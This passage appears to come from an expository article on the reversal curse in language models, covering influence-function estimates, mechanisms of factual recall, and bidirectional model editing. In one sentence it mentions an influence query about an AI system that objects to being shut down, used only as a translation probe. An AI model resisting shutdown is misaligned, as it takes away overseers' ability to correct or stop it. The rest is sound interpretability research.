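Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The last step is to ask what this movement does to the output of interest, the log-probability of a completion given a prompt. Because L is a negative log-probability, the minus sign cancels:

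influence of z = ∇log p(completion | prompt)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(z)

The first term is the query gradient, the direction of parameter change that would make the completion more probable. The last is the training-example gradient, the direction in which training on z pushes the parameters. If the two directions are similar, training on z makes the completion more probable. The matrix between them accounts for curvature, which is how steeply the loss on the other training data rises when the parameters move in a given direction. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which that loss rises slowly.

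An influence of 1 means adding one copy of the training text z would raise the completion's log-probability by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues rarely found values above 0.1. The answers they examined seem to come from small contributions by many texts.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. Large models have many equally good sets, and developers stop training before reaching any of them, so H may not have an inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore use G + λI instead. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters, and λ is a small positive number that guarantees an inverse. The formula then describes how the parameters would change if the model lowered its loss on z while staying close to its current weights and predictions. This more modest target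 is called the proximal Bregman response function.

### How EK-FAC makes the calculation feasible

The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues approximate it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

EK-FAC first treats the layers as independent, which splits the matrix into one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient at a single token is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. EK-FAC initially assumes that these vectors vary independently. Two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients, can then approximate the block, and inverting them is enough to invert it. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 40,000 outputs has 400 million weights, so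 its full block would have 1.6 × 10¹⁷ entries, while the two small matrices together have about 1.7 × 10⁹.

The eigenvalue correction removes some of the error caused by the independence assumption. It keeps the main axes of variation derived from the small matrices, but measures how much the gradients vary along each axis.

The method also needs a gradient for every candidate training text, which takes a lot of computation. Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million sequences for most of their queries, and reduced the work by comparing each training gradient with dozens of queries at once. They also limited the calculation to the MLP layers and treated the attention layers as fixed. On several small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC came about as close to the proximal Bregman response as the standard, much slower method. They did not compare its estimates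 with actual retraining.

### The first president and Zorald Pfaff

The word-order study began with the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington". The most influential training texts consistently had a phrase like "first President of the United States" before Washington's name. In larger models the wording of these texts varied a lot, but the order stayed the same.

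This alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to order, since texts with the name last might be more common. Roger Grosse raises this possibility in a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, and explains that the team wrote its own sentences to rule it out. The formula works for any sentence, including one that was never in the training data. The team made up two facts and used a sentence stating each as a query. One was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and the other named hydrogenium and oxium as the components of a substance called gleem. Both queries ended with the answer, and only the answer counted towards the probability.

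The researchers tested six groups of sentences for each fact, with the same pattern of results for both:

| Sentences | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the same meaning and the answer still last | High |
| Answer removed | Near zero |
| Answer still last, but the meaning changed | Reduced |
| Unrelated sentences | Near zero |
| Order flipped, so that the answer comes first | Much lower, but not zero |
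| Order flipped and the rest of the fact removed | About the same as for the full flipped sentence |

The Pfaff query gives the presidency and asks for the name, so it is a reverse query for the flipped sentence, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia".

The flipped sentence still has some influence, but Grosse and colleagues conclude that it comes from the name and not from the relation. When they deleted the presidency and left only Pfaff's name, the influence did not change (last row of the table), which counts against the idea that the model learns a little about the reverse direction. The name probably has influence because any text containing "Zorald Pfaff" trains the model to continue "Zorald" with "Pfaff", which the query also requires.

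A sentence's log-probability is a sum with one term for each predicted token, so its influence is also a sum of one contribution per token. In a left-to-right model, the contributions of the name at the start of the flipped sentence don't depend on what follows. Deleting the rest of the sentence, as this control does, therefore removes only the contributions of "was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia". If the total influence stays the same, those contributions add up to about zero, so learning to predict the presidency from Pfaff's name does nothing to help the model predict his name from the presidency.

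Berglund's team compared the correct name with a random one for a similar reason. Both controls separate a learned link from a general rise in the probability of a name.

### Translation

The same effect appears in translation, a general skill rather than a single fact. The query was an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by its Mandarin translation. Most of the 100 most influential training texts gave English first and Mandarin second. Grosse and colleagues reported that swapping the two languages in these texts reduced their influence at least tenfold.

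They print one example in full, a text about a singer's career:

| Version of the text | Influence |
|---|---|
| English, then Mandarin | 0.116 |
| Mandarin, then English | 0.030 |
| Mandarin only | 0.020 |

In this example, swapping the order cuts the influence by a factor of about four, less than the paper's general description suggests. But the Mandarin text, like Pfaff's name, has some influence by itself. Subtracting the Mandarin text's 0.020 leaves 0.096 for the matching order and 0.010 for the flipped order, close to a tenfold drop. The remaining 0.010 may well be noise.

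Influence functions probably detect more than matching strings of words. If they didn't, a flipped sentence would score low whatever the model had learned. In his talk, Grosse describes translating a query about an AI system that objects to being shut down into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English texts that had most influenced the original query had almost no influence on the translations. In the 52-billion-parameter model, they influenced the translations as strongly as the original. Influence functions can therefore detect learning that carries over from one language to another, but in the same family of models they detect almost none that carries over from one word order to the other.

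### Reading in the lower layers, predicting in the upper ones

Grosse and colleagues suggest a mechanism. A transformer processes its input from the bottom layer upwards, forming increasingly abstract representations, and in the top layers it has to work out the exact words to produce next. To answer the first-president query, the model therefore needs to represent the presidency in its lower layers and "George Washington" in its upper layers.

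The sentence "George Washington was the first President of the United States" reverses these roles, training the lower layers to represent Washington and the upper layers to produce the phrase about the presidency. As long as different layers don't share weights, the model has to store information about a name it has read separately from information about a name it is about to produce, so updating one doesn't directly change the other. This is a more specific form of Nanda's lookup-table argument because it specifies where in the network the two entries would be.

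Grosse and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis but did not test it. EK-FAC treats layers as independent, so each influence score splits into one part per layer, which could have helped them test it. They used this split for other purposes and found that influence was concentrated in the upper layers for famous quotations and in the middle layers for the English-Mandarin query. But they did not compare where a flipped sentence and its matching version would change the network. The hypothesis also implies that a transformer that reuses the same weights in every layer should find reversal easier, which researchers could check by training one.

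### What the result means for the two explanations

The influence results support the weak version of the lookup explanation. A single sentence contained both halves of the fact, but the estimated update helped recall in only one direction. If the network stored the fact once and could retrieve it from either half, the flipped sentence should have had more influence than Pfaff's name alone.

The weak version of the text-order explanation also depends on this result, which the influence estimates provide without relying on what is in the corpus.

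The results don't show whether the strong text-order view or the strong lookup view is correct. Influence depends on the weights at which it is measured, and those weights came from training on ordinary text. A supporter of the strong text-order view could reply that a model trained on enough facts in both orders would have different weights, at which the flipped sentence would help. One could test this by measuring influence in models trained with different shares of two-way facts. The results don't prove the strong lookup view either, because other kinds of sentences might help even if flipped ones don't.

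A neural network can also learn both directions of a fact from training on only one. Jeon and colleagues studied masked diffusion models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens. They proved that, for some weights used in both directions, a training step on the forward form also lowers the loss on the reverse form. They also found that the forward and reverse gradients pointed in similar directions in trained models of this kind. The near-zero transfer that Grosse and colleagues found may therefore not hold for other architectures or training methods.

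### Limits of the word-order study

The estimates are linear approximations for very small changes around the finished weights, and G leaves out any learning that needs several weight matrices to change together. Grosse and colleagues say that models might still learn to generalise across word orders through nonlinear processes that influence functions miss. The estimates also leave out the attention layers, which a model might use to connect the two orders.

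The timing of the measurement may also matter. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tracked the influence between different types of token during the training of Pythia, a family of open models. Some of these relationships changed sign, so measurements taken only at the end of training miss these changes. A flipped sentence might have more effect earlier in training than on a finished model.

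The evidence is also narrow. It consists of two invented facts, one translation query and the pattern for George Washington. The paper mentions similar results for some real facts, but only in passing. The models and their training data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation on them.

### How far can influence estimates be trusted?

Researchers have since tested influence methods more strictly, often with poor results. In their paper on *Bergson*, an open-source library for this kind of analysis, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and checked influence estimates against 400 retrained models. EK-FAC's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.257 with the actual effects, where 1 would mean it had ranked the effects of different data perfectly. MAGIC, which needs more computation because it traces each example's effect through the whole training run, reached 0.983.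 The effects of training data can therefore be predicted, at least in a small fine-tuning run, but EK-FAC predicts them badly.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study grammar, interprets a score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight. It does not treat the score as a direct prediction of what retraining without that sentence would do, and EK-FAC was never meant to predict retraining exactly. This interpretation is easier to defend, but it makes the scores less informative about how real training works.

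Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Mistral, on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then used influence methods to find the examples behind a harmful answer. On Llama-2, the methods' accuracy was at least 92% with 20 examples of each kind, but fell to 7.3% or less with 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples. A simple comparison of the model's internal representations was still 97.7% accurate on the second mixture. Li and colleagues blame approximation errors, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the possibility that parameters change without a matching change in behaviour. They did not test EK-FAC, but the last two problems could affect it too.

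Tests on factual knowledge are more relevant to the reversal curse. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts. For the facts that only the full model learned, they checked whether influence methods picked out the removed sentences. On average, these sentences scored higher than the rest, but at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned both of its entities. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences found by K-FAC, the simpler method behind EK-FAC, named only one of the two. Such sentences are much more common in the corpus, which partly explains their share.

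*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies one cause of such failures. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on invented facts and measured the share of a fact's training documents that each method recovered. The share EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 when each fact had one document to 0.45 when each had 50. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the ordinary training gradient for that token contains the factor 1 − p. A token that the model already predicts with confidence therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient, even if it states the fact, and less relevant tokens outweigh it.

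This could distort the results for George Washington, whose name the models already predicted well. It should matter less for Zorald Pfaff, because the models had never trained on the name. Scale may also favour the original study. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that texts that state a fact are often not those that most influence a model's answer, but that the two groups overlap more as models grow.

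The word-order study also gives EK-FAC an easier task than most of these tests, because the method has to compare short sentences made of nearly the same words rather than find a few relevant texts among millions. It passed checks within that comparison: removing the answer brought the influence close to zero, and changing the meaning reduced it. It would be odd if EK-FAC detected these changes but missed a real effect of the flipped sentences. However, small differences between scores, such as 0.030 versus 0.020, probably mean little.

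The best support comes from training experiments. Grosse acknowledges in his talk that his team had not tested the finding by retraining, and says the fine-tuning experiments by Berglund's team validate it. Berglund and colleagues call the influence results complementary evidence. The evidence that models fail to reverse facts therefore doesn't depend on EK-FAC being accurate. The claim that a large pretrained model learns nothing from a flipped sentence beyond the name depends more heavily on it.

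No published study appears to have repeated the word-order test with influence functions on an open model, although Bergson now makes this possible. In the closest study, *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) measured influence directly by fine-tuning Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, on one invented statement at a time and recording how the probabilities of other statements changed. After training on "A belongs to the set of B", with nonsense words for A and B, the model did not favour the valid reverse, "B is a set that contains A", over the invalid "B belongs to the set of A". The model did better when the prompt contained the original statement.

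Matelsky and colleagues found that influence depended strongly on shared words and only weakly on meaning, which fits the finding that Pfaff's name had as much influence as the whole flipped sentence. But they scored complete sentences, so a statement could become more probable just because it contained the newly learned words. A closer replication would score only the answer, as Grosse and colleagues did.

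## How does a transformer look up a fact, and why would the lookup run one way?

In the influence estimates, a sentence does almost nothing to help a model recall Zorald Pfaff's name from his office if it gives the name first. The way a transformer finds a fact in its weights may explain this. Researchers have studied recall mainly with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which name something (the subject) and leave the model to supply one of its properties (the attribute). In a forward query, the subject is the source and the attribute is the target.

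### Completing "Tom Cruise's mother is"

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise the account that earlier studies arrived at, though they go on to criticise it. Those studies used other facts, but for this prompt the account would run as follows:

1. In the early layers, attention copies information about "Tom" to the position of "Cruise". The vector there now represents a particular man and not just a surname.
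2. MLP layers at that position respond to the full name by adding facts about him, such as his profession, his nationality and his mother's name. A left-to-right model processes "Cruise" before it reaches "mother", so it can't yet select the fact it will need.
3. At the last position, "is", attention collects information from "mother". The vector there now represents what the prompt asks for.
4. In later layers, attention at "is" reads the vector at "Cruise", picks out the mother's name and carries it to the last position. The model outputs "Mary" and goes on to "Lee" and "Pfeiffer".

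Much of the evidence comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), who studied a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter open model GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Only attention moves information between positions, so they blocked it in a few layers at a time and measured the effect on the answer's probability. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered that probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation first and information about the subject later.

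To find out what the subject's vector contained, the researchers converted it into a ranking of possible output tokens. For Joe Montana, an American football player, the top tokens in GPT-J included "NFL", "football" and "quarterback". By the upper layers, nearly half of a typical subject's top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off the early MLP layers at this position cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

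The correct answer was rarely near the top of this ranking. Its average rank was about 1,000 in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, just before attention moved it to first place at the last position. Attention made the correct answer its top token in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLP layers. So attention selects the fact about the subject that completes the prompt, rather than just passing on the most prominent one.

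For the reverse query, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", the same process would start at "Pfeiffer". Attention could assemble her name and pass on the requested relation, "son". But if the MLP layers don't add information about her children, the last position can't retrieve her son's name.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each layer as a memory with many entries. If x is the vector that enters the layer at some position, the output, leaving out constants, is

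MLP(x) = f(k₁ · x) v₁ + f(k₂ · x) v₂ + … + f(kₘ · x) vₘ

Each neuron has a key k and a value v. The product k · x measures how well the input x matches the key, and f typically sets negative results to zero or close to it. The layer then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. The formula has a direction because it compares the input only with the keys and builds the output only from the values.

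To see what real keys respond to, the researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that triggered it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, and another to text that ended partway through a range of times.

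The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the next word of its key's strongest trigger up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero, perhaps because those layers don't yet represent information in terms of output tokens.

An "entry" for a fact is better understood as a combination of many neurons than as a single neuron. In the study, a typical input activated hundreds of neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual value. However, the study looked at general patterns in text, not at facts about people. Researchers still use the key-value reading, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

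### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model recalls a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model completes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's tokens, so the model usually loses the answer.
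3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one of the saved vectors. If the answer's probability recovers, that vector carried information the model needed.

In a Space Needle example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so restoring a vector could make a large difference.

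Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect in the last layers, as expected just before the model answers.

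Meng and colleagues also restored a vector in a low layer while holding the MLP outputs above it in their corrupted state, and the restored vector lost its effect. It kept its effect when they held the attention outputs in their corrupted state instead. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

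### One fact in a matrix

Meng and colleagues model the second weight matrix of an MLP layer as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. A matrix W stores a set of facts if multiplying it by each key gives approximately the matching value. The simplest such matrix, W = v kᵀ, stores one fact, where v is the value and kᵀ is the key written as a row.

Let A be Tom Cruise and B be Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Let k(A) = (1, 0) be the vector that identifies Cruise in the layer, and k(B) = (0, 1) the vector that identifies Pfeiffer. Let v(B) = (0.6, 0.8) be the vector that makes the model output Pfeiffer's name. Storing "A gives B" means setting W = v(B) k(A)ᵀ, which has the rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0).

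| Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| W k(A) | (0.6, 0.8) | Cruise's key returns the value for Pfeiffer |
| W k(B) | (0, 0) | Pfeiffer's key returns nothing |
| Wᵀ v(B) | (1, 0) | The transpose turns Pfeiffer's value back into Cruise's key |

The matrix therefore contains enough information to get from B to A, but the network would have to multiply by the transpose, Wᵀ, which swaps W's rows and columns. The forward pass, the computation that produces an answer, always multiplies by W. Training uses Wᵀ to work out how to change earlier layers, but not to produce answers. Even multiplying by Wᵀ would return k(A), the vector the layer uses to detect Cruise, not the vector that makes the model output his name.

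The two keys in this example are at right angles, but real keys may overlap. Even then, W x equals (k(A) · x) v(B) for any input x, so this matrix can only output multiples of v(B). If Pfeiffer's key overlapped with Cruise's, her name would make the model slightly more likely to output her own name.

The same matrix can also hold the reverse fact. If v(A) = (−0.8, 0.6) makes the model output Cruise's name, adding v(A) k(B)ᵀ gives a matrix with the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Each key now returns the other person's value. Storing the first fact did not store the reverse, because the first fills only the left column of the matrix and the reverse fills only the right.

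*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a matrix of this kind for a whole vocabulary, with one term for every ordered pair of tokens. Each term is the product of an output vector for token u and an input vector for token v, weighted by the logarithm of the probability that u follows v. The probability that v follows u appears in a different term.

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs an MLP layer that can supply whichever part of a fact is missing, whether the subject, the relation or the attribute. The layer uses three dedicated rows in each weight matrix for each pair of subject and attribute. This shows that an MLP layer can answer reverse queries, but the designers set all of this layer's weights by hand.

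The lookup explanation doesn't depend on a transformer's MLP layers, since any weight matrix can act as such a memory. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) studied a language model with neither attention nor MLP layers. Using causal tracing, they again found strong effects at the subject's last token in the early-to-middle layers and at the end of the prompt in later layers. If the lookup explanation is right, switching to another left-to-right architecture may not remove the reversal curse.

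### Nanda's argument

Nanda's lookup-table argument turns this picture into an explanation of the curse. It has five premises:

1. To complete "A is", a model has to recognise A among all possible inputs and connect it to the action of producing B. Both parts are hard.
2. The connection has to happen at a single token position. Attention therefore first brings "Tom" to "Cruise", where an MLP neuron can respond to the combination.
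3. Recognising a name and producing it are different operations. Names in the input are present in early layers and act on the input weights of MLP neurons. Names to be produced come from the neurons' output weights and matter more in late layers.
4. The difference is greater when names have several tokens. Recognising "Tom Cruise" means detecting "Cruise" with "Tom" before it, whereas producing it means outputting "Tom" and then arranging for "Cruise" to follow.
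5. Training on "A is B" strengthens the connection from A to B. The connection from B to A uses different parameters, which this training does not adjust.

The model therefore learns the fact in one direction only. Nanda adds that this is to be expected, since information flows through language models one way, from inputs to outputs. Attention can copy any name from the prompt, but in the weights a given direction in the vector space has a fixed meaning and can't stand for an arbitrary name.

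The recall studies support the first three premises fairly well. They found that information collects at the last token of the name, and that MLP layers there add much of what the model later uses. They offer less support for the last two premises. Many tested only one-token answers, or only the first token of the answer, such as "German" or "Seattle", while the reverse queries ask for full names. They also generally selected prompts that the model already answered correctly, so they show how a successful lookup works, but the blank reverse entry is only inferred.

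The argument depends most on the fifth premise. The worked example satisfies it by construction, because the keys and values stay fixed and only W changes. In real training, the vectors for both names can also change, and so can every layer that produces or uses them. If the two directions share any of these vectors or layers, training on one could affect the other.

Nanda could not think of a fix. The strong version of the lookup explanation predicts that none exists, so a single clear exception would show that at least one premise is wrong or incomplete. Wang and Sun's transformer, which used one learned vector per entity and did learn to reverse, may already be such an exception. The fourth premise doesn't apply to that model, because its names did not have several tokens.

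*Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, a blog post by an AI researcher, explains the blank entry differently. A model benefits from learning many facts to load when a common name like Cruise's appears, but it gains little from using its limited capacity on a name as rare as his mother's. This lookup explanation depends on how often a name appears in the training text, not on word order. It can't explain the results of experiments with invented people, where the names and descriptions were equally new to the model.

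### Is there a single place to look?

Later work has revised the idea that a fact is stored in a few middle MLP layers. In 2023, Geva and colleagues found that attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, also store facts. When attention supplied the answer, at least one head's weights linked the subject's tokens to that answer in 30.2% of cases for GPT-2 and 39.3% for GPT-J. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLP layers were important in GPT-type models, but that models based on Alibaba's Qwen relied more on attention.

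*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes recall as a sum of weak contributions. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads in Pythia-2.8b attend to the subject and boost words such as "Italy" and "Rome". They boost words associated with the subject even when the question is about something else. For example, one such head boosts "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Other heads attend only to "country" and boost many countries, largely regardless of the subject. A third group does both, and MLP layers also boost countries. Each contribution may be too weak to decide the answer, but they all boost "Italy".

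Hochman and colleagues asked which layers the subject's vector has to pass through before Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B can answer. They tested 2,000 prompts on each model, removing layers until they couldn't remove any more without losing the answer. The remaining path averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial token vectors as a step. It skipped at least one layer in 33.1% of cases in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen. For about 80% of the prompts, a different, usually deeper path also gave the same answer. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading", but they don't know whether the models use the alternative paths in normal operation.

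Other recent evidence points to a much smaller mechanism. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) counted the MLP neurons and attention channels behind each prediction. In a model with the design of the smallest GPT-2, eight of these components were enough to produce the same token when Oskin set all the others at that position to zero. In twelve models trained by other developers, the number ranged from two to sixteen. Oskin also added a new association to one spare neuron by choosing what it read and what it wrote, which raised the desired token from rank 578 to rank 1.

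These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Oskin counts components at the position where the model makes its prediction, while Hochman and colleagues follow the subject's vector through the layers that build it. A few components may output an answer that many others helped compute.

The reversal curse depends less on how many entries a fact has than on whether they all run in the same direction. An attention head that links "Cruise" to "Mary" also multiplies its input by a matrix and never by the transpose. The sum of a hundred copies of v(B) k(A)ᵀ from a hundred components still gives nothing when the input is k(B). However, layers feed into one another, so a chain of lookups might connect B to A even if no single component does. The one-matrix example can't rule that out.

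### The role of the relation

The worked example also leaves out the relation. Its key stands for "Tom Cruise", but the answer should depend on whether the question is about his mother or his birthplace. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Relation Also Knows* that earlier work focused too much on the subject. They repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the relation words instead of the subject. Restoring outputs at the last relation token recovered 2.23 percentage points on average, compared with at most 0.06 at any other token. The vector at that token encoded more and more words related to the relation until about layer 36 of 48.

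In their prompts, such as "Marco Reus is a citizen of", the last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, where restored vectors tend to have a large effect anyway. Still, other studies also found that the relation contributes information of its own. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who isolated relation information at the final token and inserted it into other prompts.

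A defender of the lookup explanation can include the relation in the key. The stored entry then becomes "Tom Cruise, mother, gives Mary Lee Pfeiffer", and the reverse query needs "Mary Lee Pfeiffer, son, gives Tom Cruise". These keys differ in both subject and relation, so adding the relation gives no reason to expect the first entry to answer the reverse query. But relation heads could affect a model's errors. If they favour typical answers regardless of the subject, a model with no entry for Pfeiffer could still respond with a plausible man's name.

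### Facts in the vectors for names

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) challenge the key-value account in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on invented facts and found that each subject's embedding, the vector with which the network first represents it, was approximately a sum of vectors for its attributes. The MLP layer used the relation to select the right part of this sum, rather than storing the facts. When the researchers froze the layer and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings for a new set of facts, it selected the correct answers without further training, which a lookup table for the old facts could not have done.

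On this account, Cruise's embedding would contain information about his mother, but hers need not contain anything about him. The lookup would still run one way, but from a different location. A possible exception is a model that uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score them as outputs. There, an embedding for Cruise that contains information about Pfeiffer might also make "Cruise" score higher when the network's final vector represents Pfeiffer. The reverse query could then reach the answer without a second entry. Ravfogel and colleagues did not set out to study reversal, and their main experiments use one token per entity, so it is unclear how far this would apply to full names in a large model.

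### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit a fact in GPT-J, which is unexpected if tracing shows where the fact is stored. For each of 652 facts, they measured the tracing effect in a layer and how well they could replace the fact by editing the MLP weights there. In layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well for facts with a larger tracing effect. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results explained only another 0.1%.

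Part of the reason may be that editing worked in nearly every layer tested, with average success of 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer except the last. Because all layers add to the same running vector, a strong new value in one layer can outweigh an old fact stored in others. Hochman and colleagues suggest instead that an edit succeeds if it changes any step that the subject's vector has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there.

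This result weakens one argument for one-way lookup, though it doesn't show that lookup is symmetric. Meng and colleagues report that their edits are directional, so changing a fact in both orders takes two edits. But if an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stored it, the edit's direction may come from the editing method rather than from how the model learned the original fact.

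## When a fact is edited inside a model, does its reverse change?

Editing is a useful test of the lookup explanation because it takes the training text out of the comparison, although the editing method itself may make an edit work in only one direction. Researchers choose a false statement that the training text is unlikely to contain in either order, write it into the weights, and ask the reverse question. The reverse answer should change if both directions draw on one store and the edit changes that store, but it should stay the same if each direction has its own entry.

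### How a rank-one edit works

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing. It writes a new key and value into W, the second weight matrix of an MLP layer. To make a model complete "Paris is the capital of" with "England", ROME takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on short random texts that end in "Paris" and averages the vectors that reach W at the last token of the name. The average is the key, k.
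2. It searches for a vector v that makes the model answer "England" when the layer outputs v at that token. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Paris is a".
3. It changes W so that k now returns v, while disturbing the layer's other memories as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v − Wk) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C describes how keys vary across ordinary text, and its inverse gives less weight to directions that many keys share. The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. For any other input x, the edited layer returns

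W′x = Wx + α(x) (v − Wk), where α(x) = kᵀC⁻¹x / kᵀC⁻¹k

α(x) is the share of the edit that x triggers. It is 1 for the edited key and close to 0 for an input that has little in common with that key. The question "What is the capital of England?" doesn't contain "Paris", so the edit can affect the answer only if some vector in that question resembles the key for Paris. The formula makes the edit run from key to value, but how much the keys for the two directions overlap depends on the model.

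### Reverse questions after an edit

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*, built a benchmark called BAKE to test whether editing a fact in a model also changes its reverse. One part has 4,694 edits across 25 relations whose reverse has a definite answer, and each edit comes with an open-ended reverse question. Another 3,184 edits come with only yes/no questions, because they involve relations whose reverse can have several correct answers, as in "What did Kafka write?"

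An edit to the capital succeeds in reverse if the model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "London" when asked for the capital of England. The researchers kept only edits for which the unedited model preferred the original answer, so reverse scores start at zero. These are the results for LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta:

| Editing method | Forward | Open reverse question | Yes/no reverse question |
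|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97.72% | 0.21% | 8.18% |
| MEND, which uses a second network to turn gradients into edits | 91.10% | 0.48% | 9.81% |
| MEMIT, which spreads ROME-type edits over several layers | 99.85% | 0.14% | 30.10% |
| ROME | 99.70% | 0.26% | 40.78% |
| KN, which alters individual neurons | 46.57% | 12.70% | 36.67% |

ROME's formula has a direction built in, so the method itself could be why its edits fail in reverse. Fine-tuning and MEND are better evidence because they use gradients and don't tie the new fact to a chosen key. Their reverse scores are also below 1%.

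This scoring could miss a partial success. The edit doesn't remove the model's knowledge that London is the capital of England, so "Paris" could become much more probable and still be less probable than "London". Ma, Gu and colleagues therefore measured the probabilities directly. On LLaMA-2, the average log-probability of the new answer stayed the same or fell. Berglund and colleagues got a similar result when they compared correct names with random ones after fine-tuning.

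KN is an exception, reaching 41.08% on open reverse questions with GPT-J, but it also failed on most forward questions. On LLaMA-2, it made both the old and the new reverse answers less probable and narrowed the gap between them, which raises the score without teaching the model the reverse fact.

Yes/no questions give much higher scores, probably for two reasons. "Is Paris the capital of England?" contains "Paris", so it can trigger the forward entry. The benchmark also didn't measure how often unedited models answer yes. It filtered using the open questions, and a model that is more likely to answer "London" than "Paris" to an open question may still answer yes when the question suggests Paris. The yes/no scores are therefore upper bounds on what the edits achieved.

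Ma, Gu and colleagues also tried to build the reverse into the edit. Their method, BIRD, is based on an old observation about word vectors, that the difference between "Paris" and "France" resembles the difference between "London" and "England". When it searches for the value v, BIRD also pulls the representation of the subject towards that of the new object plus the inverse relation. On LLaMA-2 this raised the yes/no score to 42.72%, but the open reverse score rose only from 0.26% to 0.28%. The lookup explanation predicts this, because BIRD changes what the layer returns for Paris, and the model never looks up Paris when it is asked about England.

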